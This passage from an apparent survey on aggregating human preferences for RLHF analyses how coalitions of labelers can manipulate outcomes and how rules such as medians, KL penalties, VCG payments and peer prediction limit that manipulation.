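In each trade, the two traders gain 2 apiece and the third voter loses 6. By the end everyone has gained twice and lost once, so everyone is 2 worse off than at the start. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably beneficial but that systematic trading can leave everybody worse off. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in a reply also titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, argued that requiring unanimity doesn't help.

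Casella and Macé report that if groups of any size may trade votes, some sequence of trades always ends in a Pareto-efficient outcome from which no group wants to trade again. In the six-proposal example, all three voters could agree to undo all the trades. But other sequences can cycle, and they conclude overall that vote trading is typically inefficient.

Buchanan and Tullock also hoped that trading would lead to the policy that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one. With separable preferences, honest voting on each issue already produces that policy, so a successful trade starts by moving away from it. For example, suppose Dan, with weights (1, −3), and Eve, with (−3, 1), join the original Ann, Bea and Cal. The honest policy, (−1, −1), now beats (1, 1) and both mixed policies by three votes to two. Ann and Bea can still trade their way to (1, 1), although they are only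 two of the five voters. Dan and Eve can reverse this with their own trade, in which he pretends to dislike humour and she pretends to dislike detail. Casella and Macé report that repeated trading reaches the majority's choice if there are only two issues or three voters, but not in general. On a labeling platform, Dan and Eve would also have to notice the first trade and find each other.

A laboratory experiment by Casella and Thomas Palfrey, which the review also covers, gives the theory some support. In more than two thirds of cases, trading stopped when no further trade would have helped. Participants also made many trades that changed no outcome, apparently because they liked holding extra votes on the proposals they valued most. Labelers who trade may therefore be less calculating than Ann and Bea.

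### Deals that the members would break

Riker and Brams assumed that legislators physically hand over their ballots, but labelers can only promise to answer in a certain way. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) studies people who can talk freely but can't make binding commitments, so any agreement must be self-enforcing. An equilibrium is **coalition-proof** if no group can improve on it through a self-enforcing deal. Robert Aumann had proposed a stricter standard in 1959, under which no group can gain by deviating. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider that too strong, because it counts deals that members would later break.

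If Ann and Bea choose between the two reports in the table, honest reporting fails Aumann's standard because they would gain by lying together, but it is coalition-proof because each of them would break that deal.

A larger deal can survive any one labeler breaking it and still fail when two break it together. In the three-feature example, suppose all three labelers agree to ask for more of everything, which raises each one's utility from −1 to 1. No labeler can change the policy by breaking the agreement alone, since the other two still outvote her. But two of them can secretly vote against the third one's favourite feature. The policy becomes (1, 1, −1), which gives the two of them 3 each and the third −5. Neither has a reason to betray the other, because the third labeler is still voting for both of their features. Their side deal is therefore stable, so the original agreement is not coalition-proof.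 Honest reporting is coalition-proof, even though all three labelers would prefer the agreement.

The weakness that breaks up harmful deals also breaks up useful ones, so a developer can't count on labelers to reach good compromises by themselves.

Repetition can make promises more credible. Casella and Macé describe a model by Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden in which patient legislators keep supporting one another's proposals because anyone who stops would lose support in later rounds. They also describe experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy in which people voted publicly on a series of issues. Cooperation was partial, and early issues passed more often than later ones. A platform that keeps answers private removes the record these exchanges depend on.

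### Asking labelers about whole packages

A developer who wants the useful compromises can ask labelers about them directly. If the three labelers in the last example compare a response that has more of every feature with one that has less of every feature, they all honestly choose the first, so nobody needs to lie or keep a promise. Casella and Macé call this bundling and treat it as an implicit form of vote trading.

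Bundling doesn't distinguish good trades from bad ones either. Ann and Bea outvote Cal in a choice between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) whether his weights are (−1, −1) or (−4, −4). In the second case, honest answers to a bundled question do the same damage as the pair's lies. A proof that no coalition gains from lying would not rule out this result, because all three answer honestly.

Whoever designs the packages also gains power over the result. Casella and Macé give an example from work by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia. There are three issues, and each voter values her own favourite at 3 and the other two at −2. All three issues fail if people vote on them separately, and they fail as a single package, since everyone would lose 1. But an agenda setter can cut each issue in half and pair the halves:

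- Half of issue 1 with half of issue 2, which voters 1 and 2 support
- Half of issue 1 with half of issue 3, which voters 1 and 3 support
- Half of issue 2 with half of issue 3, which voters 2 and 3 support

Each package gives each of its two supporters 0.5 and the remaining voter −2. All three pass, every issue is adopted in full, and each voter ends up with −1. A developer who decides which responses labelers compare has some of the same power, and could use it by accident.

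## Guarantees that weaken as the coalition grows

Among rules that settle each feature by a separate vote, only a dictatorship leaves coalitions with nothing to gain. A developer who wants more than one person's preferences to count must therefore let coalitions have some influence, but can try to limit how much the members gain, how much everyone else loses, or how far the policy moves. These amounts can differ a lot. When Ann and Bea traded votes, each gained 4 and Cal lost 16, so a cap of 5 on each member's gain would have allowed the trade.

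### A cap on a group's favourite response

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a limit on the outcome, which they call population-bounded manipulability. They sort people into groups by first choice and write w for a group's true share of the population. The members of one group may then report any rankings they like. The property requires that, whatever they report,

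probability of the group's favourite ≤ γ₁ · w + γ₂

where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. The cap reaches 100% only when w does, so no group can be certain of getting its favourite unless it is the whole population. A larger γ₁ gives a lower cap. Random dictatorship has γ₁ = 1, which means that a group with 10% of the population can't get its favourite above 10%.

The Borda rule has no such cap. In an example from the paper, 30% of people rank A first, B second and C third, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda score, so RLHF without a KL penalty would always choose it. If B's supporters all falsely rank A last, B wins with certainty. Maximal lotteries have no cap either. A group with a third of the population can sometimes raise its favourite's chance of winning as close to 100% as it likes.

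Random dictatorship requires each labeler's first choice, which pooled comparisons don't reveal. Suppose a third of labelers rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. The win rates are the same as if two thirds ranked them A, B, C and one third C, B, A, but random dictatorship should choose B a third of the time in the first population and never in the second.

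Kim and colleagues' algorithm works from win rates alone. It finds each response's lowest win rate against any rival, u, and then chooses each response with probability proportional to its u. A response's u is never below its share of first choices, because the people who rank it first prefer it in every comparison. The cap follows in three steps:

1. The group can't raise its favourite's u by lying, since its members already prefer that response to everything else.
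2. The group can't push any other response's u below that response's own share of first choices, because those supporters haven't changed their answers. The rivals' values therefore add up to at least 1 − w.
3. The favourite's probability is therefore at most u / (u + 1 − w), which never exceeds (1 + w)/2.

A 10% group can thus reach at most 55%. Since u can't exceed 1, the formula in step 3 gives a slightly lower cap of 1/(2 − w), or 52.6% for this group. The table shows what happens in the earlier example if B's supporters rank A last.

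| Rule | Honest: A, B, C | After the lie: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Proportional to lowest win rate | 44%, 36%, 20% | 30%, 45%, 25% |
| Random dictatorship | 30%, 45%, 25% | 30%, 45%, 25% |

B's supporters can still gain by lying under the proposed rule. If they value B at 1 and C at 0, lying helps them as long as they value A at less than about 0.64. But they end up with 45%, exactly their share of the population.

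The cap is a poor guide to how much a group gains by lying, because a response can come close to the cap even when everyone reports honestly. For example, if 10% of people rank a response first and everyone else ranks it second, with their first choices widely scattered, the algorithm gives that response nearly 53%.

The cap also covers only groups whose members share a first choice. In the example where ten labelers each have a private favourite and all rank the same compromise second, the algorithm chooses the compromise 47% of the time if they report honestly. If the cap applied here, it would be 50%, because nobody ranks the compromise first. If two labelers with different favourites both pretend to rank it first, its chance rises to 53%, and if all ten do so, it wins with certainty. Such a deal may be welcome, as it was under random dictatorship, but coalitions can use the same technique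 to promote a response that outsiders hate. Outsiders also get little protection from a small coalition inside a large group that shares a first choice, because the cap depends on the size of the whole group. If 1% of labelers collude and 40% share their first choice, the cap is 70%.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When a single group manipulated its rankings, the probability that its favourite was chosen rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. The rise was less than 0.1 points under a version of the new rule that gives slightly more weight to widely preferred films. However, the new rule chose less popular films than RLHF did. The original version's picks were preferred to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's.

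A developer who records which labeler gave each answer, and can work out each labeler's first choice, doesn't need this compromise. Random dictatorship then caps a 10% group at 10%. Much of the gap between 10% and 55% therefore comes from pooling the data.

### How far a minority can move a median

A median limits how far a coalition can move the outcome, whatever each member wants. Suppose a fraction f of labelers, less than half, collude and all report very high numbers. The lower half of all reports is then honest. In a large pool, it makes up 0.5/(1 − f) of the honest reports, so the coalition can't push the median above that percentile of honest opinion. If the members report very low numbers instead, the median can't fall below the percentile (0.5 − f)/(1 − f).

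| Share of labelers who collude | Lowest percentile of honest reports | Highest percentile of honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44th | 56th |
| 30% | 29th | 71st |
| 45% | 9th | 91st |
| More than 50% | No limit | No limit |

In statistics, a rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of reports that a coalition must control to move the result without limit. The median's breakdown point is 50%, the highest possible for a rule of this kind. The average's is zero, because one sufficiently extreme report can move it anywhere.

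We can't convert a limit in percentiles into a distance unless we know how the honest reports are spread. If labelers' ideal answer lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words, a 10% coalition can move the median by about 14 words and a 30% coalition by about 57. But if 52% of honest labelers want 100 words and 48% want 500, a coalition with 4% of the pool can move the median from 100 words to 500.

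The Pessimistic Median of MLEs has the same strength and weakness when it amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A 10% coalition can reverse a feature only if at most 56% of honest labelers agree about it, and a 30% coalition only if at most 71% do. The coalition therefore can't reverse strong majorities, but it can reverse all the narrow ones at once.

### When attackers control some of the comparisons

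Research on corruption-robust RLHF aims to limit the harm to everyone else. According to Kleine Buening et al., Mandal et al. assume that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data and can change both the labelers' answers and the features of the responses. Bukharin et al. and Cheng et al. assume the attacker can only reverse answers. This narrower assumption fits paid labelers who choose between responses that someone else supplies, while the broader one is closer to a chatbot whose users both write the prompts and rate the replies.

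No method can remove the harm completely. Suppose a coalition supplies 10% of the comparisons between two responses, and the overall win rate is 50%. The honest win rate could then be anything from 44.4% to 55.6%. The same limits apply to the median, for the same reason. In the Bradley-Terry model, they correspond to a difference in reward of up to 0.22 in either direction. Even unlimited data won't narrow the range if the coalition keeps its share of the comparisons.

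The uncertainty about rewards is much greater for one-sided comparisons. If the overall win rate is 90%, the honest rate could be anything from 89% to 100%, and a 100% win rate implies an infinite difference in reward. A theorem about the effect of corruption on rewards therefore has to assume that rewards are bounded, or make another assumption with the same effect.

These theories are stated in terms of the number of corrupted comparisons, which can differ greatly from the number of corrupt labelers. If 1% of labelers each answer ten times as many questions as everyone else, they supply about 9% of the data. A coalition can also concentrate on one subject. If it supplies 1% of all comparisons, it could give every answer on a topic that accounts for 0.5% of the data. A guarantee about average performance may still hold, since the topic is rare, but it would not protect users who ask about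 it.

Sincere minorities can also look like attackers. The poorer students in the Pell Grant example disagree with most users, and their answers form a consistent pattern, as a coalition's would. A method that gives less weight to unusual answers could silence these students.

### Limiting how hard each person can pull

A developer can use the geometric median to give every voter the same limited influence, instead of searching for bad answers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as the point where the forces cancel when every voter pulls towards her reported position with one unit of force, however far away that position is. A voter who exaggerates can change the direction of her pull but not its strength. With an average, the pull grows with distance, so one extreme report can move the average anywhere.

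This gives a simple limit on coalitions. Suppose all honest reports lie within a distance R of some centre, and the geometric median is at a greater distance D from it. From there, every honest voter pulls roughly back towards the centre, at an angle whose sine is at most R/D. The honest voters' combined pull in that direction is at least (1 − f) · √(1 − R²/D²) per voter in the whole pool, and the colluders can oppose it with at most f. The forces can therefore balance only if

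D ≤ R · (1 − f) / √(1 − 2f)

A 10% coalition can't push the result beyond 1.01R, a 30% coalition beyond 1.11R, or a 45% coalition beyond 1.74R. These limits don't depend on the number of features. The formula doesn't limit movement inside the region where the honest reports lie, so it offers little protection when honest labelers disagree widely.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that the rule may make polarization worse. A strategic voter does best by reporting a position closer to the directions in which other voters disagree most. If everyone does this, their reports cluster along those directions, which increases the incentive to do it again. Voters could end up ignoring every issue except the most divisive one. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose a skewed geometric median, which rescales the space before computing the median so that pulls along polarized directions count for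 less.

A further modification makes the limit proportional to the number of colluders. The developer adds a pull towards a default position, such as the model's behaviour before training. This pull grows by W for each unit of distance from the default. A coalition that adds c new accounts adds at most c units of force, so it can move the policy by at most c/W. If c existing labelers change their reports, they can move it by at most twice as much, because each can reverse her pull. With W = 100, ten new accounts can move the policy by at most 0.1, and a hundred can move it by at most 1.

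Honest labelers face the same limit. If a thousand of them want a policy 5 units from the default, they pull with a force of 1,000 against a resistance of 500, so the policy moves the full 5 units. Ten honest labelers who want the same policy move it by only 0.1 units. The method therefore suits a platform with many honest labelers better than a new one, where the developer can't yet tell a few enthusiasts from a few fake accounts.

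Developers often apply a similar pull to ordinary reward models by adding a penalty of (ρ/2) · ‖θ‖² to keep the fitted weights θ from growing too large. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this shifts the impact vector by exactly −ρ times the fitted weights. By the same reasoning as for the default position, a coalition that supplies a fraction f of the comparisons can move the fitted weights by at most f · A/ρ, where A is the largest difference in features between two responses. With A = 2 and ρ = 0.1, a 10% coalition can move them by at most 2. With these values, the penalty also keeps the fitted weight vector from being longer than 10, which limits how strongly the model can reflect honest preferences.

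A tighter bound holds in Wojtowicz and colleagues' limiting case, where pooled RLHF behaves like a random dictatorship. The impact vector is then an average of the vectors each labeler would choose, weighted by their shares of the labels. A coalition with 10% of the labels controls only 10% of that average, so no member can gain, and no outsider can lose, more than 10% of the distance between her best and worst possible policies. This bound holds only under the conditions described earlier for that case.

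### The KL penalty as a privacy mechanism

Differential privacy also limits each person's influence. It requires that a change in one person's data multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, describes its purpose as limiting the harm people suffer from having their data used in a computation. A person whose data has little effect on the output can change little by lying. McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, used this to design auctions in which bidders have little incentive to misreport, and pointed out that the protection extends to coalitions.

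*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Avigad, 2008), a slide deck, gives the main bounds. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, one liar can gain at most e^ε − 1. If t people change their reports together, the expected value of any non-negative quantity rises by a factor of at most e^(εt). That quantity can be the coalition's total utility, so the limit still holds if members pay each other.

McSherry and Talwar's main tool, the exponential mechanism, chooses an outcome with probability proportional to a fixed starting probability times exp(ε · score). The optimal RLHF policy has the same form, with the base model as the starting distribution, the reward as the score and β in place of ε. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that sampling from the policy protects privacy without extra noise.

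The result for coalitions is easiest to see if labelers rate each response from 0 to 1 instead of comparing pairs. In this setup, the reward is the average rating, and an honest labeler's ratings equal her utilities.

1. A coalition that makes up a fraction f of labelers can change any response's reward by at most f.
2. Each term π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)) therefore changes by a factor between e^(−βf) and e^(βf), and so does the sum of all the terms.
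3. A response's probability is its term divided by the sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(2βf). The same is true of each person's expected utility.

Because utilities never exceed 1, a member gains at most e^(2βf) − 1. An outsider keeps at least a fraction e^(−2βf) of the utility she would have had if the coalition had been honest. The guarantee therefore limits gain, harm and movement. It also applies to coalitions with mixed preferences and to attackers who don't care about their own utility.

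A small β gives strong protection, but it also keeps the policy close to the base model. To bound the cost, let y* be the response with the highest average rating. A policy that always gave y* would pay a penalty of ln(1/π_base(y*))/β in the training objective. The trained policy does at least as well on that objective, so its welfare is below the best possible by at most

ln(1 / π_base(y*)) / β

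The table assumes that the base model gives the best response 1% of the time. Entries above 1 appear as "no limit" because no gain or loss can exceed 1.

| β | Welfare loss, at most | Gain for a 0.1% coalition, at most | Gain for a 1% coalition, at most | Gain for a 10% coalition, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.22 | No limit |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.22 | No limit | No limit |

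No row gives a useful limit on both the welfare loss and the gain of a 10% coalition. With β = 10, a coalition of 1% can gain no more than 0.22 per member, but honest labelers may already lose up to 0.46. The trade-off looks even worse if we apply the formula to a single long response. If a response has 100 words, each with a probability of one half, the logarithm is about 69, and even β = 100 allows a loss of 0.69. This bound is too pessimistic, because many other responses would be about as good. The developer can replace π_base(y*) in the formula with the total base probability of all responses at least as good as some target, and measure the loss from that target.

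*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) removes individuals' remaining incentive to lie. It usually uses the exponential mechanism, but with a small probability it uses one that penalizes lying instead. If each person's utility depends only on her own information, the combination is strategyproof, and with n participants its result is within about 1/√n of the best possible. A group's potential gain from lying under the exponential mechanism grows with its size, so a penalty that deters one liar may not deter a coalition.

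### Why ordinary RLHF offers less protection

The derivation relied on ratings with a fixed range. Standard RLHF instead fits rewards to comparisons, and those rewards can grow without limit as win rates approach 100%. In the colour example, if the five labelers rate their first, second and third choices 1, 0.5 and 0, and the developer averages the ratings and trains with β = 5, the policy gives red 59%, blue 36% and green 5%. If one blue supporter falsely ranks red last, the probabilities become 45%, 45% and 10%. With her true ratings as utilities, she gains about 0.02, compared with about 0.15 from the same lie under fitted Bradley-Terry rewards. The gain is smaller partly because averaging produces smaller gaps between rewards, so the same β has less effect on the policy. At this β, the general bound allows a labeler with a fifth of the votes to gain any amount, so it can be very loose.

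Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for fitted rewards too. If the comparisons cover all features well, then changing one answer has a privacy cost of

ε₀ = (2 + 2e^(2B)) · k₁ · d · β / n

where B is the maximum length of the reward model's weight vector, d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and k₁ is larger when coverage is worse. With B = 1, k₁ = 1, ten features, β = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, ε₀ is about 0.017. A coalition that controls ten answers can then gain at most 0.18 per member. One that controls a hundred answers has no useful limit, although that is only 0.1% of the data. If B is 3 instead of 1, the cost of each answer is 48 times higher, and with thousands of features the bound would protect against almost nobody.

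The bound also holds only if training finds the exact optimum. Zhang and colleagues show that an approximate policy is nearly as private if the probability it gives each response has a small enough relative error compared with the optimal policy. This is hard to check for a language model because it has too many possible responses to list. Developers may also sample at a low temperature, which makes likely responses even more likely and has much the same effect as raising β.

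Repeated use weakens privacy more than it weakens protection against lying. An observer who sees T responses can combine information from all of them, so the privacy loss can be up to T times as large. A labeler's average utility over T responses, however, changes by no more than the factor for a single response, because each of the utilities being averaged changes by no more than that factor.

Adding noise to each answer before training gives stronger privacy but requires much more data. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with this design, the policy's shortfall on the training objective shrinks in proportion to 1/((e^ε − 1)² · n). By that formula, strengthening the protection from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 requires about 270 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

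Noise of this kind can even help a coalition if labelers add it themselves. The usual method reverses each answer with a known probability, and the developer corrects for the average effect. At ε = 0.1, it reverses 47.5% of answers, so the developer has to scale up the remaining signal by a factor of about 20. A colluder who skips the random reversal and submits her chosen answer directly then has about 20 times an honest labeler's expected influence. To prevent this, the developer or someone else the labelers can't control would have to add the noise.

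### How many labelers it takes to change a vote

A developer can't learn from worst-case bounds how large a coalition needs to be in practice. In a 2008 paper on how often coalitions can manipulate elections, Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer found a threshold of about √n for most common voting rules, where n is the number of voters outside the coalition. They assumed that these voters choose their rankings independently, along with some further conditions. As n grows, the probability that the coalition can change the winner falls to zero if the coalition grows more slowly than √n, and approaches 100% if it grows faster.

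The reason is easiest to see when honest labelers are equally likely to prefer either of two responses. With 10,000 such labelers, the margin is typically about √10,000 = 100 votes. If a coalition adds 10 votes, its preferred response wins 54% of the time. With 100 votes it wins 84% of the time, and with 200 votes 98%. A coalition of 2% therefore almost controls the vote, even though the median's breakdown point seems to protect against any coalition short of a majority. The two results are consistent because the coalition moves the outcome only slightly in terms of honest percentiles, which is enough to change the winner when the population is evenly divided.

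The threshold holds only when opinion is evenly divided. If each honest labeler has a 52% chance of preferring the first response, its expected lead among 10,000 labelers is 400 votes. A coalition of 100 then overturns the result about 0.1% of the time, and a coalition would need around 400 members for an even chance. When opinion leans by a fixed percentage, the coalition has to be a fixed percentage of the population. A developer could estimate the required size from the comparisons by checking which decisions have narrow margins, though a coalition that has already voted will have distorted those margins.

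A policy that samples its responses also changes less abruptly than a vote. Suppose the 10,000 honest labelers are evenly split between two responses, each labeler rates their preferred response 1 and the other 0, and the policy starts with equal probabilities. With β = 100, a coalition of 100 raises the probability of its favourite from 50% to about 73%. With β = 1,000, the probability rises to almost 100%, and the policy behaves like a winner-take-all vote. Keeping β well below √n would prevent such a coalition from having much effect, but it would also make the policy less responsive to honest majorities with the same margin, because the ratings alone don't show which labelers belong to a coalition.

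## Paying or weighting labelers to tell the truth

A cap on influence restricts honest labelers as well as liars. If the developer can charge or pay labelers, it can instead let them influence the policy and charge them for the loss their influence causes everyone else.

### How a payment makes honesty best

The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. Each participant i reports a value bᵢ(x), in money, for every possible outcome x. The mechanism picks the outcome x* with the highest total and charges participant i

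cᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ bⱼ(x) − Σⱼ bⱼ(x*)

where both sums run over everyone except i. This is the amount by which her participation makes the others worse off, going by their own reports.

If her true values are vᵢ, she ends up with

vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ bⱼ(x*) − maxₓ Σⱼ bⱼ(x)

Her report can't change the last term. The first two terms add up to everyone's total value, which the mechanism maximises when she reports honestly, so lying can't increase that total.

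### Two groups that exaggerate together

Suppose groups 1 and 2 each value outcome B at 3, and group 3 values outcome A at 10. Group 3 is always honest in the table.

| Claims for B by groups 1 and 2 | Winner | Payments by groups 1, 2, 3 | Net gains of groups 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (honest) | A | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 4 |
| 11 and 3 | B | 7, 0, 0 | −4, 3, 0 |
| 11 and 11 | B | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

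If group 1 exaggerates alone, it pays 7 for something worth 3. If both groups exaggerate, each group's claim alone is enough to make B win, so neither appears to have changed the result and neither pays anything. The developer loses its revenue of 6, and the total value of the outcome falls from 10 to 6.

This deal is more stable than the vote trades between Ann and Bea, where each did better by breaking her promise. If group 1 goes back to reporting 3, B still wins and group 1 still pays nothing, so it has no reason to break the deal and make group 2 pay 7.

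Payments also let a party gain by lying through several accounts, because one account's report changes another account's bill. Without payments, a strategyproof rule prevents this if the party has one set of preferences. With payments, a party that values B at 6 would have to pay 10 to get it with a single account, but pays nothing if it uses two accounts that each report a value of 11.

*Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018), a paper on electricity markets, lists collusion and false identities as weaknesses of VCG. It argues that full immunity to collusion is impossible because no mechanism can stop all the sellers from inflating their prices at once. It therefore aims only to stop losing bidders from profiting by collusion and any bidder from profiting by using several identities. VCG fails even this narrower test here, because groups 1 and 2 lose when they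 are honest but profit by colluding.

### Payments for fine-tuning

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to groups that share one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider maximises the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, a group that values every response, but not equally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite.

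The payment is

pᵢ = S₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) − S₋ᵢ(θ*)

where S₋ᵢ is the other groups' total reward minus the penalty, θ* is the trained model and θ₋ᵢ is the model that the provider would have trained without group i. Sun and colleagues prove that honesty about both rewards and size is then each group's best strategy, and that an honest group never ends up with a negative net gain.

The collusion example also works in this setting. Rewards can't exceed 1, so a group can't claim to value a response at 11, but a group of three can claim to have eleven members. Suppose training starts from equal probabilities for A and B and uses a KL penalty with coefficient 1. If groups 1 and 2 each claim eleven members, each pays about 0.31 for a model worth almost 3 to it. If they each claim fifteen, each pays less than 0.01.

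Sun and colleagues also show that with a KL penalty, these payments are essentially unique. Any others that make honesty best for each group can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. This rules out a payment rule that also stops pairs, at least if colluders can pay each other and reports can take any value in a range:

1. Two groups that share their money act as one, so their combined payment must have the VCG form too.
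2. This is compatible with VCG payments for each group only if the highest achievable total, W, is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on group 1's report and a part that doesn't depend on group 2's.
3. W(3, 3) + W(11, 11) would then have to equal W(3, 11) + W(11, 3), where the numbers are the two groups' claims for B. In the example, the left side is 10 + 22 = 32 and the right side is 14 + 14 = 28.

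A developer who wants to stop such pairs therefore has to give up either maximising welfare or exact honesty by individuals.

Computing the payments also takes an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Using checkpoints saved during the main run requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early preserves honesty but may make some payments negative. Noise in the reward models also weakens the guarantee. If each reward is off by at most ε, a group of w members can gain up to 2wε by lying, which is 0.2 for ten members and an error of 0.01. In tests on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, one group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but the higher payment outweighed the benefit. The tests didn't include groups lying together.

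Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, avoid the extra training. They point out that VCG can lose its guarantee when the developer finds only an approximate optimum, which is the normal case for language models. Their auction, MOSAIC, lets advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply. It generates a short list of candidate replies, adjusts their probabilities according to the advertisers' reported rewards, and draws one. An honest advertiser's expected net gain is

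τ · ln Σ π₋ᵢ(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/τ)

where the sum runs over candidates y, π₋ᵢ(y) is the probability of y if she had stayed out, rᵢ is her reward and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The payments of Sun and colleagues give the same formula, but with a sum over all possible responses. MOSAIC is in effect an exact VCG mechanism on a short list, so honesty is best however short the list is. In experiments with two advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the ideal distribution. An advertiser who dislikes the candidates can still end up with a loss.

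*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging labelers. Each labeler reports how strongly she favours each answer, as probabilities, and wants the combined opinion to be close to her own. With closeness measured by squared distance, the combined opinion is the average. Suppose nine labelers give an answer 20% and a tenth gives it 60%. If the tenth claims 100%, her squared distance from the result falls from 0.130 to 0.102, but her charge rises from 0.014 to 0.058, so she does better by being honest. If eight labelers give the answer 20% and two give it 60%, the two gain by both claiming 100%, because each one's squared distance plus charge falls from 0.114 to 0.103.

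Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges through taxes, or a company through lower pay. Adding a fixed wage wouldn't affect labelers' honesty, because the wage doesn't depend on their answers.

### What collusion-resistant payments cost

Researchers usually relax the problem of preventing collusion. A common weaker standard, t-truthfulness, covers only coalitions of up to t members. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) keeps the strongest standard, under which colluders act as one party and exchange money freely, but gives the auction designer additional information.

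Knowing more about participants' possible values can help prevent collusion. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) finds mechanisms that no coalition can exploit, even with side payments, in some settings where each participant has one of two known values. For example, suppose the developer knows that group 3 values A at 10 and that groups 1 and 2 each value B at either 3 or 11. It could pick B whenever group 1 or 2 reports 11, and then charge each of those two groups 5. If both value B at 3, they wouldn't collude to get it, because together they would pay 10 for something worth 6 to them.

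When one group values B at 3 and its neighbour values it at 11, the first group has to pay 5 for an outcome it can't refuse. The fixed price also fails to keep groups honest if their values for B can be any number. If the two groups value B at 7 and 2, honest reports lead to A, but the first group could claim 9 and get B, which it values at 7, for 5.

Another approach is to let participants pay each other openly. In the original example, group 3 could offer 3.5 each to groups 1 and 2 to accept A, which is more than B is worth to them, and still keep 3. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) designs a mechanism for such deals but warns that they may reduce efficiency or fairness, especially when some participants have more bargaining power. It also assumes that people accept any deal that doesn't hurt them, but in practice someone may reject a deal that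 gives her 1 and another person 1,000.

### Paying labelers by comparing their answers

Developers normally pay labelers, so they would rather reward honest answers than charge for influence. They have no answer key for matters of taste, but they can compare labelers' answers with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends considering such methods, known as peer prediction, for RLHF.

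The simplest version pays two labelers if they give the same answer, which encourages people to hide minority views. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer response A to response B. Those who prefer A expect 85% of the others to prefer it too. Those who prefer B expect 60% of the others to prefer A, so they are more likely to be paid if they answer A.

Peer prediction instead treats each answer as a forecast of another labeler's answer. "A" counts as a forecast that the other labeler will say A with probability 85%, and "B" as a forecast of 60%. The developer pays one dollar minus the squared error of the forecast. A labeler who prefers B now expects 76 cents if she answers honestly and 70 cents if she says A. A labeler who prefers A expects 87 cents if she answers honestly and 81 cents if she says B.

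Honest labelers earn 85 cents on average, but if everyone always says A, they all earn 98 cents. Nobody would want to break this agreement, since answering B would pay only 84 cents.

A smaller group can profit too. In a large pool with random matching, members of a group that always says A earn more than the honest average once the group makes up about 9% of labelers. Above about 31%, even an outsider who prefers B does better by saying A, if she knows about the group.

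A developer can stop this scheme by using many prompts and paying labelers for their rate of agreement on the same prompt minus their rate of agreement across different prompts. Always saying A then earns nothing, because the two rates are equal. But suppose the group always picks the longer response, and A is longer half the time. Its members agree on every shared prompt but on only half of the pairs of different prompts, so they score 50 points, while honest labelers in the example score 8.

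*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) presents peer payments that resist a given number of colluders. The cost rises exponentially once colluders make up more than half the population, and it is much higher if they can pay each other. The designer also has to know how many colluders to expect. A scheme built for a large coalition may not stop every smaller one, although according to the paper this is unlikely to matter in practice.

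*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* deals with sensors that measure carbon in soil, not with RLHF. Its main theorem assumes that the parties reporting the measurements don't collude, but the paper also analyzes collusion. Each party reports a bell curve and is paid according to how well the curve predicts another party's reading. These payments depend only on the differences between reports, so if every party adds the same bias, the penalty for it disappears and the carbon estimate rises by the full amount of the bias.

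Each colluder's penalty shrinks as a partial coalition grows, because there are fewer outsiders to disagree with. If four of eight parties collude, each colluder disagrees with four of her seven peers. If seven collude, each disagrees with only one, while the honest party disagrees with all seven and bears the largest penalty. Collusion could also be profitable despite a positive penalty, because the landowner who sells the carbon credits could pay the coalition more than it loses.

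### Giving more weight to accurate labelers

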